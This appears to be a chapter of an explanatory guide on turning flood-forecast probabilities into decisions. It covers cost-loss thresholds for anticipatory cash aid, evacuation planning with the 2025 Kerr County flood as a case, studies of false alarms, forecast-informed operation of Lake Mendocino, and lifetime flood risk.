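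The Red Crescent's plan for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh uses two triggers. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2021) approved money for volunteers to start identifying vulnerable households when the first trigger is met. This happens when at least 50% of a 51-member ensemble shows, 15 days ahead, a one-in-five-year flow lasting at least three days. The Red Crescent pays cash grants only if the second trigger is then met, which requires the national five-day forecast to show the river staying at least 0.85 metres above its danger level for three days. IFRC expected two in five activations of the first trigger to be false.

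An earlier version of the plan had its main test in June 2020. WMO's *Early action to save lives in Bangladesh amid severe flood forecast* (2020) reported a probability above 50% of a one-in-ten-year flood, which the five-day forecast confirmed. Households that received help lost 9% of their cows and calves, while a comparison group lost 22%. An organisation needs this kind of evidence to estimate L, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

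GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, based its trigger in Kogi, Nigeria, on the extent of flooding. *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (GiveDirectly, 2025) explains that payments began when flood maps made from Google's AI forecasts showed water covering 20% of a community's area. Staff also checked the forecasts against residents' observations of the river. The 20% is a share of land, not a probability, so it isn't comparable with C/L. A map showing 25% of a community under water would meet the trigger whether the chance of that flood was 40% or 90%.

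GiveDirectly sent $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October 2024, before the flood peaked on 21 October. Identity checks delayed payments to another 1,400 people until 24 October, after the peak. All 53 communities flooded, so no payment was in vain. But GiveDirectly had chosen them because they were especially prone to flooding, and paying everyone each September, regardless of the forecast, might have worked as well that year. The report doesn't give the rate of acting in vain that the charity would have accepted. A charity giving cash can justify a fairly high rate, because a poor family still benefits from $105 if the river stays low.

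### Where the simple rule needs changing

The rule assumes that the user knows C and L. Verkade and Werner warn that the ratio of C to L can be quite uncertain and can change with the height of the flood and the lead time. A rough estimate may still be enough. If acting costs 2 and the avoidable loss is between 5 and 20, the threshold is between 10% and 40%. Using the corrected forecasts from the invented example, this user should act at 45% and 60% and wait at 2%, wherever the loss falls in that range. The decision depends on the exact loss only for the forecasts of 10% and 24%, which occur on 75 of the 1,000 days.

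Acting also seldom prevents all the damage, so L should include only the part it would prevent. Suppose a flood would do £20,000 of damage to a house, and spending £1,000 on moving furniture would save £5,000. The threshold is then 20%, rather than the 5% obtained by using the full £20,000. If there is a 50% chance of finishing the move in time, the expected saving halves and the threshold rises to 40%. For Glasgow, Verkade and Werner assumed that warnings would achieve half of the possible savings, since some residents would not receive them or respond effectively.

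A household that a single flood could ruin has reason to act at a lower probability than the one that minimises its average cost. For example, suppose a household with savings of £12,000 can spend £2,000 to prevent a £10,000 flood loss. If only the average matters, its threshold for acting is 20%. If it considers every halving of its savings equally bad, the threshold is about 10%, because a flood it hadn't prepared for would leave it with £2,000.

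Richardson describes a way to find such thresholds without assigning monetary values. The user compares definitely paying for protection with a gamble between the best outcome (no cost and no flood) and the worst (a flood without protection). The user's threshold is the probability of the worst outcome at which the two options seem equally good. This method can cover harms that have no market price, though when lives are at risk, the user also has to consider how long people need to get out.

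The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting for an updated forecast, although most flood forecasts change from day to day. Suppose the chance of a flood is 30%, acting today costs 2 and the avoidable loss is 10. The threshold is then 20%, so under the rule the user should act today. But suppose tomorrow's forecast will be either 60% or 0%, with equal probability, and acting tomorrow costs 3. Waiting and acting only if the forecast rises costs 1.5 on average, which is less than the cost of acting today. If acting tomorrow would cost more than 4, the user should act today.

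Waiting can also make the action less effective. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* examines the choice between acting early on a weaker forecast and acting later with less effect. Participants in GiveDirectly's earlier pilots said that receiving the money several days before a flood did not give them enough time to make full use of it.

Acting in stages can avoid some of this conflict, as it did in Bangladesh in 2024. According to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025), the Jamuna forecast met the first trigger on 9 July, and volunteers began distributing warnings and surveying households. By 14 July, the forecast showed the river falling, so the Red Crescent did not pay the grants. The water did not reach the trigger level later in the season either, although monsoon flooding that year led IFRC to launch an appeal to help 400,000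 people.

IFRC later reported that 248,188 of the 259,432 Swiss francs allocated were unspent, so the first stage cost only about 4% of the budget. Preparation that cheap could justify a first trigger well below 50% if starting earlier would get more grants out in time. But the accounts don't reflect the downside for the about 5,800 households that gave volunteers their details as possible recipients and received no cash.

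## Deciding whether to evacuate

The cost–loss rule works for evacuations too, as long as the costs and losses include deaths and injuries. Evacuation can prevent drownings, but it can also kill people in car crashes or during hospital transfers. The action threshold is the expected harm from leaving divided by the harm that leaving would prevent if the flood came. This threshold can be a few percent or less for people who only have to walk uphill, and tens of percent for a whole city.

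### What enters the decision

An official or camp manager can estimate most of what the threshold depends on before any storm arrives:

- how many people are in places the water could reach, and how many of them can't leave without help
- how long it would take to make the decision, wake people and move them
- whether the flood would arrive while people are asleep
- how likely people are to meet floodwater or heavy traffic on the way out
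- what an unnecessary evacuation would cost in accidents, lost income and trust

All the numbers in the following table are invented. They treat $10 million of disruption as being as bad as one death.

| | Riverside camp | Whole city | City's low-lying districts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who move | 200 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths prevented if the river floods | 0.4 | 30 | 27 |
| Deaths caused by moving | 0.006 | 4 | 0.4 |
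| Disruption, in equivalent deaths | 0.002 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Action threshold | 2% | 30% | 3% |

The campers leave by walking uphill, so moving them does little harm. In this example, one river flood in 25 reaches the cabins at night and would kill ten sleeping campers, an average of 0.4 deaths per flood. The threshold for evacuating is a 2% probability of the river flooding. If the forecast instead gave the probability of water reaching the cabins, the threshold would be 0.08%. Both thresholds lead to the same decision, but a manager who applied one of them to the wrong forecast would be using a threshold 25 times too high or too low.

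The time of day matters almost as much. In the afternoon, most campers would see the water coming and walk away. If an afternoon flood that reached the cabins would kill one person instead of ten, the threshold for the river flooding would rise from 2% to 20%. A forecast of 10% would therefore justify moving the campers before bedtime but not in the afternoon.

The city's 30% threshold falls to about 3% if officials evacuate only the low-lying districts, where nearly all the deaths would occur. Accurate maps of where the water would go can therefore change an evacuation decision more than a better probability estimate could. The threshold for evacuating the whole city also depends on how much weight officials give to disruption, which is a value judgement. It would be 13% if they gave disruption no weight, and 47% if they gave it twice the weight used to calculate the 30% threshold.

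### Waiting for a surer forecast

Forecasts usually become more certain as a flood approaches, but there is less time to leave. Suppose it takes 12 hours to empty the invented city and the flood is only six hours away. Evacuating might now prevent only 15 deaths, while ten people would drown in their cars, for a net saving of five lives if the flood came. The evacuation would also cause harm equivalent to nine deaths whether the flood came or not, so even a 100% flood probability would not justify it. Moving to upper floors or nearby high ground would be safer.

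Suppose the flood probability for the low-lying districts is 10% twelve hours ahead. Three hours before the flood would arrive, the forecast will be either 70% or 0%. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance of seeing 70% is one in seven. An evacuation started then could prevent only a third of the deaths. Officials could also prepare at 10%, by positioning buses, waking staff and moving people who need help. Assume that these preparations do harm equivalent to 0.05 deaths and allow a full evacuation started at 70% to prevent 80% of the deaths.

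| Plan | Average net lives saved | Full evacuations in vain |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate at 10% | 1.8 | 90% |
| Wait for 70% | 0.8 | 30% |
| Prepare at 10%, evacuate at 70% | 2.0 | 30% |

Waiting for 70% avoids most of the unnecessary evacuations but saves fewer than half as many lives as leaving at 10%. The staged plan does best, but its advantage depends on how much time the preparations save. If they saved only enough time to prevent half the deaths, leaving at 10% would be better. Officials should therefore test a staged plan with a drill, preferably at night, before relying on it.

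A rule such as "evacuate at 70%" needs a deadline. The plan should include the latest time people can leave safely and what to do if the forecast is still uncertain then. If the probability is above the threshold at the deadline, people should leave.

### Kerr County, 4 July 2025

When the Guadalupe River flooded in Kerr County, Texas, people received too little usable warning even though forecasters had seen a threat. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) reports that, as of September 2025, the wider flood had killed at least 135 people. Of these, 117 died in Kerr County, including 37 children, and two people were still missing there. The times below are from the same review and are in Central Daylight Time.

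| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | The local forecast office issues a flood watch for eight counties, including Kerr |
| 7:58 p.m. | The office extends the watch to 7 a.m. |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | The office issues a flash flood warning that triggers phone alerts in parts of the county, including Hunt |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:33 a.m. | The office forecasts moderate river flooding at Kerrville |
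| 3:39–3:43 a.m. | Calls to the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office fail |
| 4:03 a.m. | The office declares a flash flood emergency for the area around Hunt |
| 4:32 a.m. | The office reaches the sheriff's office |
| 5:10 a.m. | The Hunt gauge gives its last reading, 37.52 feet (11.4 metres) |
| 5:34 a.m. | The office issues a flash flood emergency for the river from Hunt through Kerrville |
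| About 6:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Kerrville |
| 6:19 a.m. | The office reaches the emergency coordinator |

The flood watch came nearly 14 hours before the river reached flood stage at Hunt. *ABC13 meteorologist looks into timeline of weather alerts* (Smith, 2025) reports that the watch mentioned possible rainfall totals of 5 to 7 inches. But a watch means only that conditions favour flooding, and this one triggered no phone alerts. Forecasters also emailed their partners twice that afternoon and evening, and again at 2:45 a.m.

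The 1:14 a.m. warning gave Hunt 106 minutes of lead time, well above the Weather Service's goal of 65. Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream, had 26 minutes, counting from the 5:34 a.m. warning that first triggered phone alerts there. The 3:33 a.m. river forecast for Kerrville came almost two and a half hours before the river reached flood stage, but it predicted only moderate flooding, and the Weather Service doesn't send that kind of warning to phones. The river at Kerrville then rose about 32 feet in 90 minutes, according to *Summary of the Central Texas floods in early July 2025* (Moore, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025).

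NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, objected to judging lead times for single places because its goal is an average over all warnings. The local office averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods that week. The inspector general replied that an average conceals how little notice some communities receive. The average is a reasonable way to assess the office over time, but the notice each community receives matters more for planning an evacuation, since longer lead times in other towns didn't help Kerrville's residents.

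Even the 106 minutes applied only to the gauge at Hunt. Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp where more than two dozen people died, is about five miles upstream, so its lead time was probably shorter. There was no gauge above the camp on that fork of the river. A rain gauge six miles south-west of Hunt had recorded 1.17 inches by the time of the first warning, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal meteorologists detail the science behind the flood*. It then recorded 5.22 inches in the hour from 2:22 a.m.

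The alert also had to wake people who were asleep. The Kerr County Lead reports court testimony that the camp's director slept through it, and that the first emergency call from the camp came at 3:57 a.m. Harvey (2025) reports in *Texas flood forecasts were accurate. It wasn't enough to save lives* that the county had no warning system of its own and that the camp's published policy apparently barred campers from having phones. A sleeping camper without a phone could easily have received no warning, despite the 106 minutes of official lead time.

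### Which rainfall outlook was in force

The Excessive Rainfall Outlook for the hours of the flood was Slight, a probability of at least 15%. The University of Maryland's *Catastrophic Flooding Strikes Texas* (2025), by the university's satellite liaison to the Weather Prediction Center, reports that the Center's forecast for the 24 hours ending at 7 a.m. on 4 July was Marginal early on 2 July and was raised to Slight at 2:31 p.m. that day. A map in Click2Houston's *Meteorologically what happened in the Texas Hill Country floods* (2025) also shows the Guadalupe under a Slight risk from the night of 3 July into the morning of 4 July.

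The official text summaries were less specific. The Weather Prediction Center's *Short Range Forecast Discussion* (2025) from early 3 July mentioned a Slight risk through Friday morning in the Southern High Plains and Southern Rockies, but didn't name the Hill Country. That afternoon's discussion described a Marginal risk in western Texas for 4 July. This apparently referred to the outlook period starting at 7 a.m. that day, about two hours after the last reading at Hunt. Someone who looked up the risk for 4 July could therefore have read a forecast for the wrong period.

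The outlook also covers new rain, not water already in a river. On the afternoon of 4 July, *FEMA Region 6 Weather Threat Briefing* (Wiley, 2025) listed a Slight risk of flash flooding for west-central Texas and, on the same page, major flooding along the Guadalupe. An official watching only the outlook's category would have missed the river flooding, which was the more urgent danger.

Shorter-range forecasts sounded more serious as the evening went on. According to The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon*, a forecaster at the Center wrote at 7:10 p.m. on 3 July of "concerning trends" for storms that could form repeatedly over the same part of the Hill Country and drop more than 3 inches of rain an hour. NOAA's *Weather Whiplash in Texas* shows a message that flash flooding was likely overnight, with significant impacts possible. A camp that checked the outlook only in the morning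 would have missed this change.

### What calibration could have changed

The flood doesn't show that the outlook was miscalibrated, since floods should follow some forecasts of 15%. Even a perfectly calibrated outlook could have given 15% that night without indicating how severe the rain would be.

Better forecasts of where the rain would fall could have helped more. The main US high-resolution ensemble indicated that heavy rain was possible in central Texas, but put the heaviest rain in the wrong place and over too small an area, according to *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026). Recalibrating the probabilities could not have corrected the location. The paper's AI model, FitzRoy, forecast extreme rain more consistently from one run to the next. But the case studies are all of storms that turned out to be severe, so they can't show how often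 FitzRoy forecasts extreme rain that doesn't occur.

Researchers have since produced the kind of local flood probability that a camp could use. *Inunda* (2026) describes a flood model for the Kerrville area that uses rainfall from an 18-member version of the Warn-on-Forecast System. Its maps show the share of members with water deeper than 10 cm, from forecasts starting every half hour between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. on 4 July. With 18 members, the lowest probability above zero is 5.6%, so a camp with a 2% threshold would have to move if a single member showed a flood. Even if no member showed one, the true probability could still be above 2%. If it were 5% and the members were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that none of the 18 would show a flood.

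Calibration also matters less when the probability is far above the threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that water reaches the camp's cabins after one flash flood warning in 20. That is a 5% chance, more than 60 times the camp's threshold of 0.08%. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the campers should still move. They would need only a rough record of what had followed earlier warnings and a plan to walk uphill whenever a warning arrived at night. Calibration matters more for the invented city, where an official who evacuated at a stated probability of 35% would make the wrong choice if the true frequency were 25%.

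The county's officials also did not answer their phones, which calibration could not have changed. Some of them had no account on the forecast office's messaging system, and forecasters made their first recorded calls about 40 minutes after the river reached flood stage at Hunt. A second contact on duty overnight, a siren or a gauge upstream would have addressed these problems directly, though nobody can know how many lives each would have saved.

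### Waiting for a High risk

A High risk in the Weather Prediction Center's Excessive Rainfall Outlook is rare and usually serious, so an official might consider using it as the trigger for evacuation. The center's *Excessive Rainfall Outlook High Risks (2010-2022)* (2024) counts 186 High risk days in 13 years, about 4% of all days. Those High risk days accounted for 36% of US flood deaths and 80% of flood damage.

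| Share of the US total, 2010–2022 | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| High risk days | 36% | 80% |
| Moderate risk days | 21% | 6% |
| All other days | 43% | 14% |

Anyone who acted only on High risk days would therefore have been unprepared on the days when 64% of the deaths occurred. The true figure is probably higher, because the Weather Prediction Center also counts deaths in Slight and Moderate areas that adjoin a High area. The Center's web page *ERO High Risks can foreshadow extreme flash-flood impacts* puts the share of deaths on High risk days slightly higher, at about two in five.

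These figures apply more to the "High" risk category than to a 70% probability, because the category's definition changed twice during the period. The damage figures also depend heavily on Hurricane Harvey in 2017, which caused 48% of all US flood damage in those years. Without Harvey, High risk days accounted for 61% of the damage and 33% of the deaths.

A High risk still deserves a strong response. High risk days averaged about 2.5 flood deaths, roughly 14 times the average for all other days. At least one person died or was injured on 46% of High risk days, compared with 23% of Moderate risk days. But it would be a mistake to leave people asleep beside a river because the category is lower. Kerr County was under a Slight risk on the night of the flood, and a camp with a threshold of a few percent should have had someone awake and listening for warnings.

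A year later, the forecasts for the same region were much stronger. In July 2026, the Center issued a Moderate risk three days ahead, followed by three High risk days in a row (University of Maryland, *Multi-Day Flash Flooding Event Strikes Texas Hill Country*, 2026). The danger again came overnight, and on the morning of 16 July, flash flood emergencies covered parts of Kerr and Uvalde counties (Navarro and Katz, *Flash Flood Emergencies issued for Kerr and Uvalde counties amid catastrophic flooding*, 2026).

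At least two people died in the 2026 flood, according to Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country* (2026). Officials credited new sirens and gauges, early briefings and residents' memories of 2025. But the rain was also spread over several days, and much of the flooding was downstream of the summer camps, so comparing this flood with the 2025 one can't show how many lives the stronger forecasts saved. One camp in Uvalde moved more than 300 campers only after floodwater had washed out its main access road, which suggests that a good forecast days ahead doesn't guarantee an early departure.

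### Experiments on probabilities and false alarms

Officials often worry that people will misunderstand probabilities, or stop responding after too many false alarms. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested both concerns in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). In three experiments, volunteers used forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to pay for salting the roads, and faced a larger penalty if they didn't salt and the roads froze. Some volunteers also saw the probability of freezing, some received advice on whether to salt, and some received both.

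Participants who saw probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. People with ordinary temperature forecasts became reluctant to act when the forecasts became less accurate, but seeing probabilities reduced this effect. Advice alone didn't improve decisions, but combining it with a probability produced the best results.

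In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants again chose whether to salt roads, this time with advice that recommended unnecessary treatment at different rates. Decisions were worse when the false alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low, since advice with few false alarms tends to miss more freezes. Slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on compliance with the advice or the quality of decisions, but adding a probability to the advice improved both.

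These results are a good reason not to raise a warning threshold just to remove a few false alarms. They are weaker evidence about evacuations, because the participants were awake, had time to think and risked only a penalty in a game. The participants also made the same kind of decision many times and saw each result, whereas a family may face one serious flood in a lifetime.

Records of real warnings suggest that false alarms can do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes in areas with different rates of recent false alarms. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The areas may differ in other ways that the analysis missed, and sheltering from a tornado for a few minutes is less disruptive than leaving home overnight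 for a flood. Still, the size of the effect is a reason to count lost trust among the harms of an unnecessary evacuation.

Researchers have used games to study flood decisions more directly. In *Do Probabilistic Forecasts Lead to Better Decisions?*, Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013) gave people at a 2012 geoscience conference a series of flood forecasts and asked them to choose what to do. In a later game (Arnal, Ramos and colleagues, 2016, *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast*), participants at several workshops decided whether to pay for flood protection and how much to pay for a forecast. The amount they would pay for a forecast depended partly on how good they thought their earlier forecasts and their own decisions had been.

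This could be a problem for a calibrated forecaster, because an official who has just ordered an unnecessary evacuation may value the next forecast less, even if the forecast behind the evacuation was sound. The players in the later game were weather and water forecasters and researchers, so the result may not apply to mayors or camp managers, who have less experience with probabilities.

### Numbers or plain instructions

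The strongest reason to publish flood probabilities is that people have different thresholds for evacuating. The hypothetical camp should move at 2% and the hypothetical city at 30%, so no single instruction based on the forecast would suit both. Officials can also use the probability to plan the next few hours, for example by preparing at 10% and deciding what would justify a full evacuation. And people who know the forecast was 10% have less reason to feel deceived when the river stays low.

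Someone woken by an alert at 3 a.m. needs an instruction. They have no time to work out how high the probability must be to justify leaving, and they may decide that a 5% chance is low enough to go back to sleep. People can also misunderstand which place or event a probability refers to, as surveys about rain forecasts have shown. The organisation issuing the alert usually knows more than the recipient about how quickly the river can rise and which roads will flood.

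In Kerr County, the messages sent to phones were less direct than the longer bulletins, which the inspector general reproduces beside them. The 3:35 and 4:03 a.m. bulletins told people to move to higher ground, the second in capital letters. Neither phone message included those words. Both described the danger and told people not to travel unless they were fleeing an area subject to flooding or were under an evacuation order. Someone in a riverside cabin had to work out that the exception applied to them.

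The warning labels also made the flood's severity hard to judge. The local forecast office marked every flash flood warning as at least "considerable", because the lowest level doesn't trigger phone alerts. This was a sensible way to reach more people in a dangerous area, but it gave the 1:14 a.m. warning the same damage label as much less serious ones. The office issued the higher label, "catastrophic", about an hour after the river reached flood stage at Hunt.

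Numbers are therefore more useful to officials and site managers before the flood, and instructions are more useful to the public once it is time to act. A message to the manager of an invented riverside site could read:

"There is a 10% chance that the river at Mill Bridge will pass 6 metres between midnight and 6 a.m. At that level, water enters the lower cabins. The last 90 times we forecast a 10% chance of the river passing 6 metres, it did so 9 times. We will update this forecast at 8 p.m. If you can't move people safely after dark, you would need to decide then."

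The manager's message to the people in the cabins should be much shorter:

"The river may flood tonight. Walk up to the dining hall now and sleep there. Do not drive. Staff will tell you when it is safe to return."

People who want the probability could find it on a linked page or ask the staff, but nobody should have to read it before leaving the cabin.

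## Using flood probabilities to operate and design infrastructure

Dam operators decide how much water to release this week using a forecast that the next day's forecast can correct, and they can compare forecasts with outcomes every winter. Engineers decide how high to build a flood wall using an estimate of the yearly chance of flooding. The wall will stand for decades even if that estimate is wrong, and a flood may not test it until after the engineers retire.

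### A reservoir with two jobs

Lake Mendocino lies behind Coyote Valley Dam near Ukiah, in northern California. Its operators have to balance leaving room for floods against storing water for the summer. Under the old rules, which date from the 1950s, the lake could hold no more than 68,400 acre-feet from November to the end of February. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The US Army Corps of Engineers released any water above that limit as quickly as feasible, whatever the weather forecast. The limit then rose to 111,000 acre-feet by 10 May. Water starts to flow over the dam's ungated spillway at 116,500 acre-feet.

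Sonoma Water, the local utility that controls releases when the lake is lower, describes how releasing water in winter can lead to a shortage later. Heavy rain in late 2012 filled the lake well above the winter limit, and operators released much of the water. Very little rain fell after January 2013, and by May the utility had to ask the state for emergency permission to reduce the river's minimum flow.

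Forecast-informed operation means keeping this water when no large storm is coming and releasing it before one arrives. The approach suits the Russian River because all its major floods come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can often see crossing the Pacific days ahead.

### How 61 forecasts set a release

Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, describe a rule that works directly from an ensemble:

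1. The National Weather Service issues 61 possible sequences of river flow for the next 15 days.
2. A computer model runs each sequence into the lake, assuming that the dam releases no flood water.
3. For each day ahead, the model calculates the share of the 61 runs in which the lake rises above 111,000 acre-feet.
4. If that share is above the limit for any day, the model finds a release that brings it back within the limit, without breaking the rules on downstream flooding and sudden changes in flow.

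The limit, called the risk tolerance, was zero for the first six days in Sonoma Water's preliminary study and then rose daily to 30% on day 15. A higher tolerance for distant days makes sense because operators will see many more forecasts before then. A tolerance of zero still allows some risk, because an event with a 2% chance can easily appear in none of the 61 runs. For 8 February 1986, just before the largest flood in the test record, the forecast risk was above the tolerance from day 6 to day 15, so the model would have started releasing water.

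In *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, Delaney, Hartman and colleagues chose these tolerances by simulating more than a thousand candidate curves, rather than deriving them from the cost–loss rule. They gave high scores to curves that left plenty of water in the lake on 10 May and allowed little flow above flood stage at Hopland, a town downstream. Any curve that let water over the spillway scored zero.

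Delaney and colleagues checked the method by splitting the years 1985–2010 in five ways, each time choosing the best curve from 16 years and testing it on the other ten. Three of the splits produced the same curve, which they adopted. Only one split left the 1986 flood out of its 16 years, and the curve it produced caused a spill when tested on the ten years that included that flood. They concluded that the adopted curve was probably overfitted too, because the record held so few extreme events. Even the 1986 flood was smaller than the one-in-50-year event that engineers designed the spillway for.

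*Synthetic forecast ensembles for evaluating forecast informed reservoir operations* (Brodeur, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) generates artificial ensembles that statistically resemble the real ones, which provides more test cases. CW3E, a research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, reports that operations based on a newer version of the method performed well at five California reservoirs, including Lake Mendocino. Artificial ensembles are a much harder test than replaying the 26-year record, but they still rely on errors like those in past forecasts, and the dangerous case may be a storm that forecasters get wrong in a new way.

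### When the ensemble is wrong

The share of runs above 111,000 acre-feet is a raw probability, so the rule works as intended only if the ensemble is calibrated. Delaney and colleagues tested its calibration with forecasts for past dates. If all 61 runs are equally plausible, the real inflow should be equally likely to fall in any of the 62 intervals below, between and above them. From December to March, the forecasts were too low, and the real inflow fell near or above the highest run far too often, especially in the first six days of the forecasts.

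The largest tenth of forecasts did better, with results consistent with a calibrated ensemble from day 4 to day 15. This is reassuring because these forecasts prompt most of the advance releases, but the test could easily have missed a moderate error, since it spread about 312 forecasts over 62 positions, or about five for each. Operators also act on low forecasts, which had the worse bias, by keeping water in the lake. That bias does little harm when 2,000 acre-feet arrive instead of 1,500, but it does a lot when a storm predicted to be small turns out to be large.

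Suppose the lake holds 80,000 acre-feet and operators tolerate a 30% chance that it will exceed 111,000. The lake then has room for another 31,000 acre-feet. If 30% of the forecast runs bring more than 40,000 acre-feet, operators need to release 9,000 in advance.

| Real inflows, compared with the ensemble | Inflow with a true 30% chance of being exceeded | Release needed | Result of releasing 9,000 |
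|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 40,000 | 9,000 | As intended |
| 25% higher | 50,000 | 19,000 | Lake 10,000 too full |
| 25% lower | 30,000 | 0 | 9,000 wasted |

If an ensemble has too little spread, its probability can stay near 0% for too long and leave operators fewer days to act. They need those days because the dam can release only about 8,000 acre-feet a day at normal winter levels, and less if the river downstream is already high.

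### Two winters, and the rules that followed

The Army Corps tried a cautious version of the ensemble rule in water years 2019 and 2020 (October to September). In midwinter, operators could keep up to 11,650 acre-feet above the old limit, about a quarter of the space set aside for floods. They released any water beyond that as before, no matter how dry the forecast was.

In mid-March of the wet 2019 winter, the lake held nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than it would have under the old rules, but operators released the surplus by early April, so the season ended with no gain. Earlier, in late February, an atmospheric river had unexpectedly stalled over the basin, giving operators less warning than usual. Jasperse and colleagues report that operators still managed the lake safely. The Army Corps nevertheless became wary of letting the lake refill earlier in spring and left that change out of the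 next trial.

The winter of 2020 was the third driest in 127 years, and by its end the trial had left over 11,000 acre-feet more water in the lake, a gain of 19%. About 5,000 acre-feet of that came through a tunnel from another river in February, when no rain fell, and would have flowed out to sea under the old rules. Most of the benefit that winter therefore came from correct forecasts of dry weather. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* says the extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

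Simulations covered more conditions than two winters could. Jasperse and colleagues simulated the years 1985 to 2017 and added eight artificial floods, made by enlarging four real storms to the size expected once in 200 or 500 years. The percentages below compare each rule with the old rules.

| Release rule | Typical storage on 10 May | Spill rate, 1% annual chance | Spill rate, 0.2% annual chance | Average flood damage a year |
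|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | – | – | – | $15.2 million |
| Ensemble, extra storage capped | +15% | −79% | −55% | $14.9 million |
| The same, with earlier spring refill | +20% | −80% | −56% | $14.9 million |
| Ensemble, no seasonal limit | +27% | −61% | −28% | $15.1 million |
| Five-day single forecast | +18% | −61% | −30% | $15.2 million |

Every forecast rule stored more water and spilled less. Flood damage barely changed, because the dam controls only 7% of the Russian River's basin and most flooding comes from water that never passes through the dam. The results for the rarest floods are the least reliable, because the researchers enlarged the forecasts along with the storms, which assumes that forecasters would predict a 500-year storm about as well as they predicted an ordinary large one.

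The success of the trials also provides little evidence about such floods. Sonoma Water reports seven years of interim operation without any increase in downstream flooding. If a flood big enough to reach the spillway has a 2% chance each year, there is an 87% chance of seven years passing without one, however good the release rule is.

The permanent rules are simpler than the ensemble method. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) proposed letting operators keep the extra 11,650 acre-feet based on five-day forecasts that give a single value instead of a probability. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that officials held a signing ceremony for the new manual in October 2025, and that the Corps still decides whether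 to use the extra space. Sonoma Water still runs the ensemble model at least daily in winter and spring and sends the Corps its recommended releases. It reports a 20% gain in storage in the first year under the new manual.

Dropping the probabilities from the formal rule may have reduced its benefits only slightly. In the simulations, the five-day rule stored almost as much water as the best of the capped ensemble rules, though it reduced spills by less. But the comparison favors the five-day forecast. The researchers had no full archive of single-value forecasts, so they made substitutes from the ensemble, often using a value higher than three-quarters of the runs. That choice adds a safety margin that a forecaster's best estimate might not have.

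Federal policy is also cautious about forecasts. A regulation quoted by Talbot and Yeates (2026), who work on the Army Corps' forecast programme, has allowed operators to plan with forecasts since 2016, but calls for releases to follow observed conditions as far as practicable.

### Closing a barrier

A storm-surge barrier is a gate across an estuary that operators close to keep out high water. Closing it is a smaller commitment than emptying part of a reservoir because operators can reopen it after the tide, so the action threshold can be very low. In a hypothetical case, a closure costs £50,000 in staff time and shipping delays and would prevent £50 million of damage. By the cost–loss rule, operators should then close the barrier at any flood probability above 0.1%.

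An ensemble of 50 runs can't show a probability that small. Operators could instead close the barrier whenever the forecast peak comes within a fixed distance of the level at which the town floods. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 cm, that distance is 62 cm.

This margin is very sensitive to the assumed size of the errors. If their standard deviation is actually 25 cm, the chance of flooding when the forecast is just outside the margin is 0.66%, more than six times the threshold. Leaving the barrier open on such a tide saves £50,000 but adds an expected loss of about £330,000. If the standard deviation is 15 cm, a margin of 46 cm would be enough, and operators close the barrier needlessly whenever the forecast falls between the 46 cm and 62 cm margins.

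Floods are too rare for operators to check a threshold of 0.1% by counting them. But where there are two high tides a day, operators get about 700 forecast errors a year, so they can soon estimate the standard deviation of these errors. They should analyze stormy tides separately, because errors on those tides may be larger and are the ones that matter.

### From one year to a lifetime

A flood wall has to work in every year of its life, so its designers start from the annual exceedance probability, the chance that a flood reaches or passes a given level in any one year. If that chance is p, and years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is

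1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the annual chance of a flood is p, the chance of no flood in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% annual chance over 30 years, this is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood.

| Annual chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 60 years | Over 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% | 70% |
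| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 21% |

A planner who says that a site has "a 70% chance of flooding" could mean a 2% annual chance over 60 years or a 1% annual chance over 120 years. A forecaster who says the same thing could mean tomorrow. A 70% chance over several decades might justify raising a building's floor, but a 70% chance tomorrow is a reason to leave tonight.

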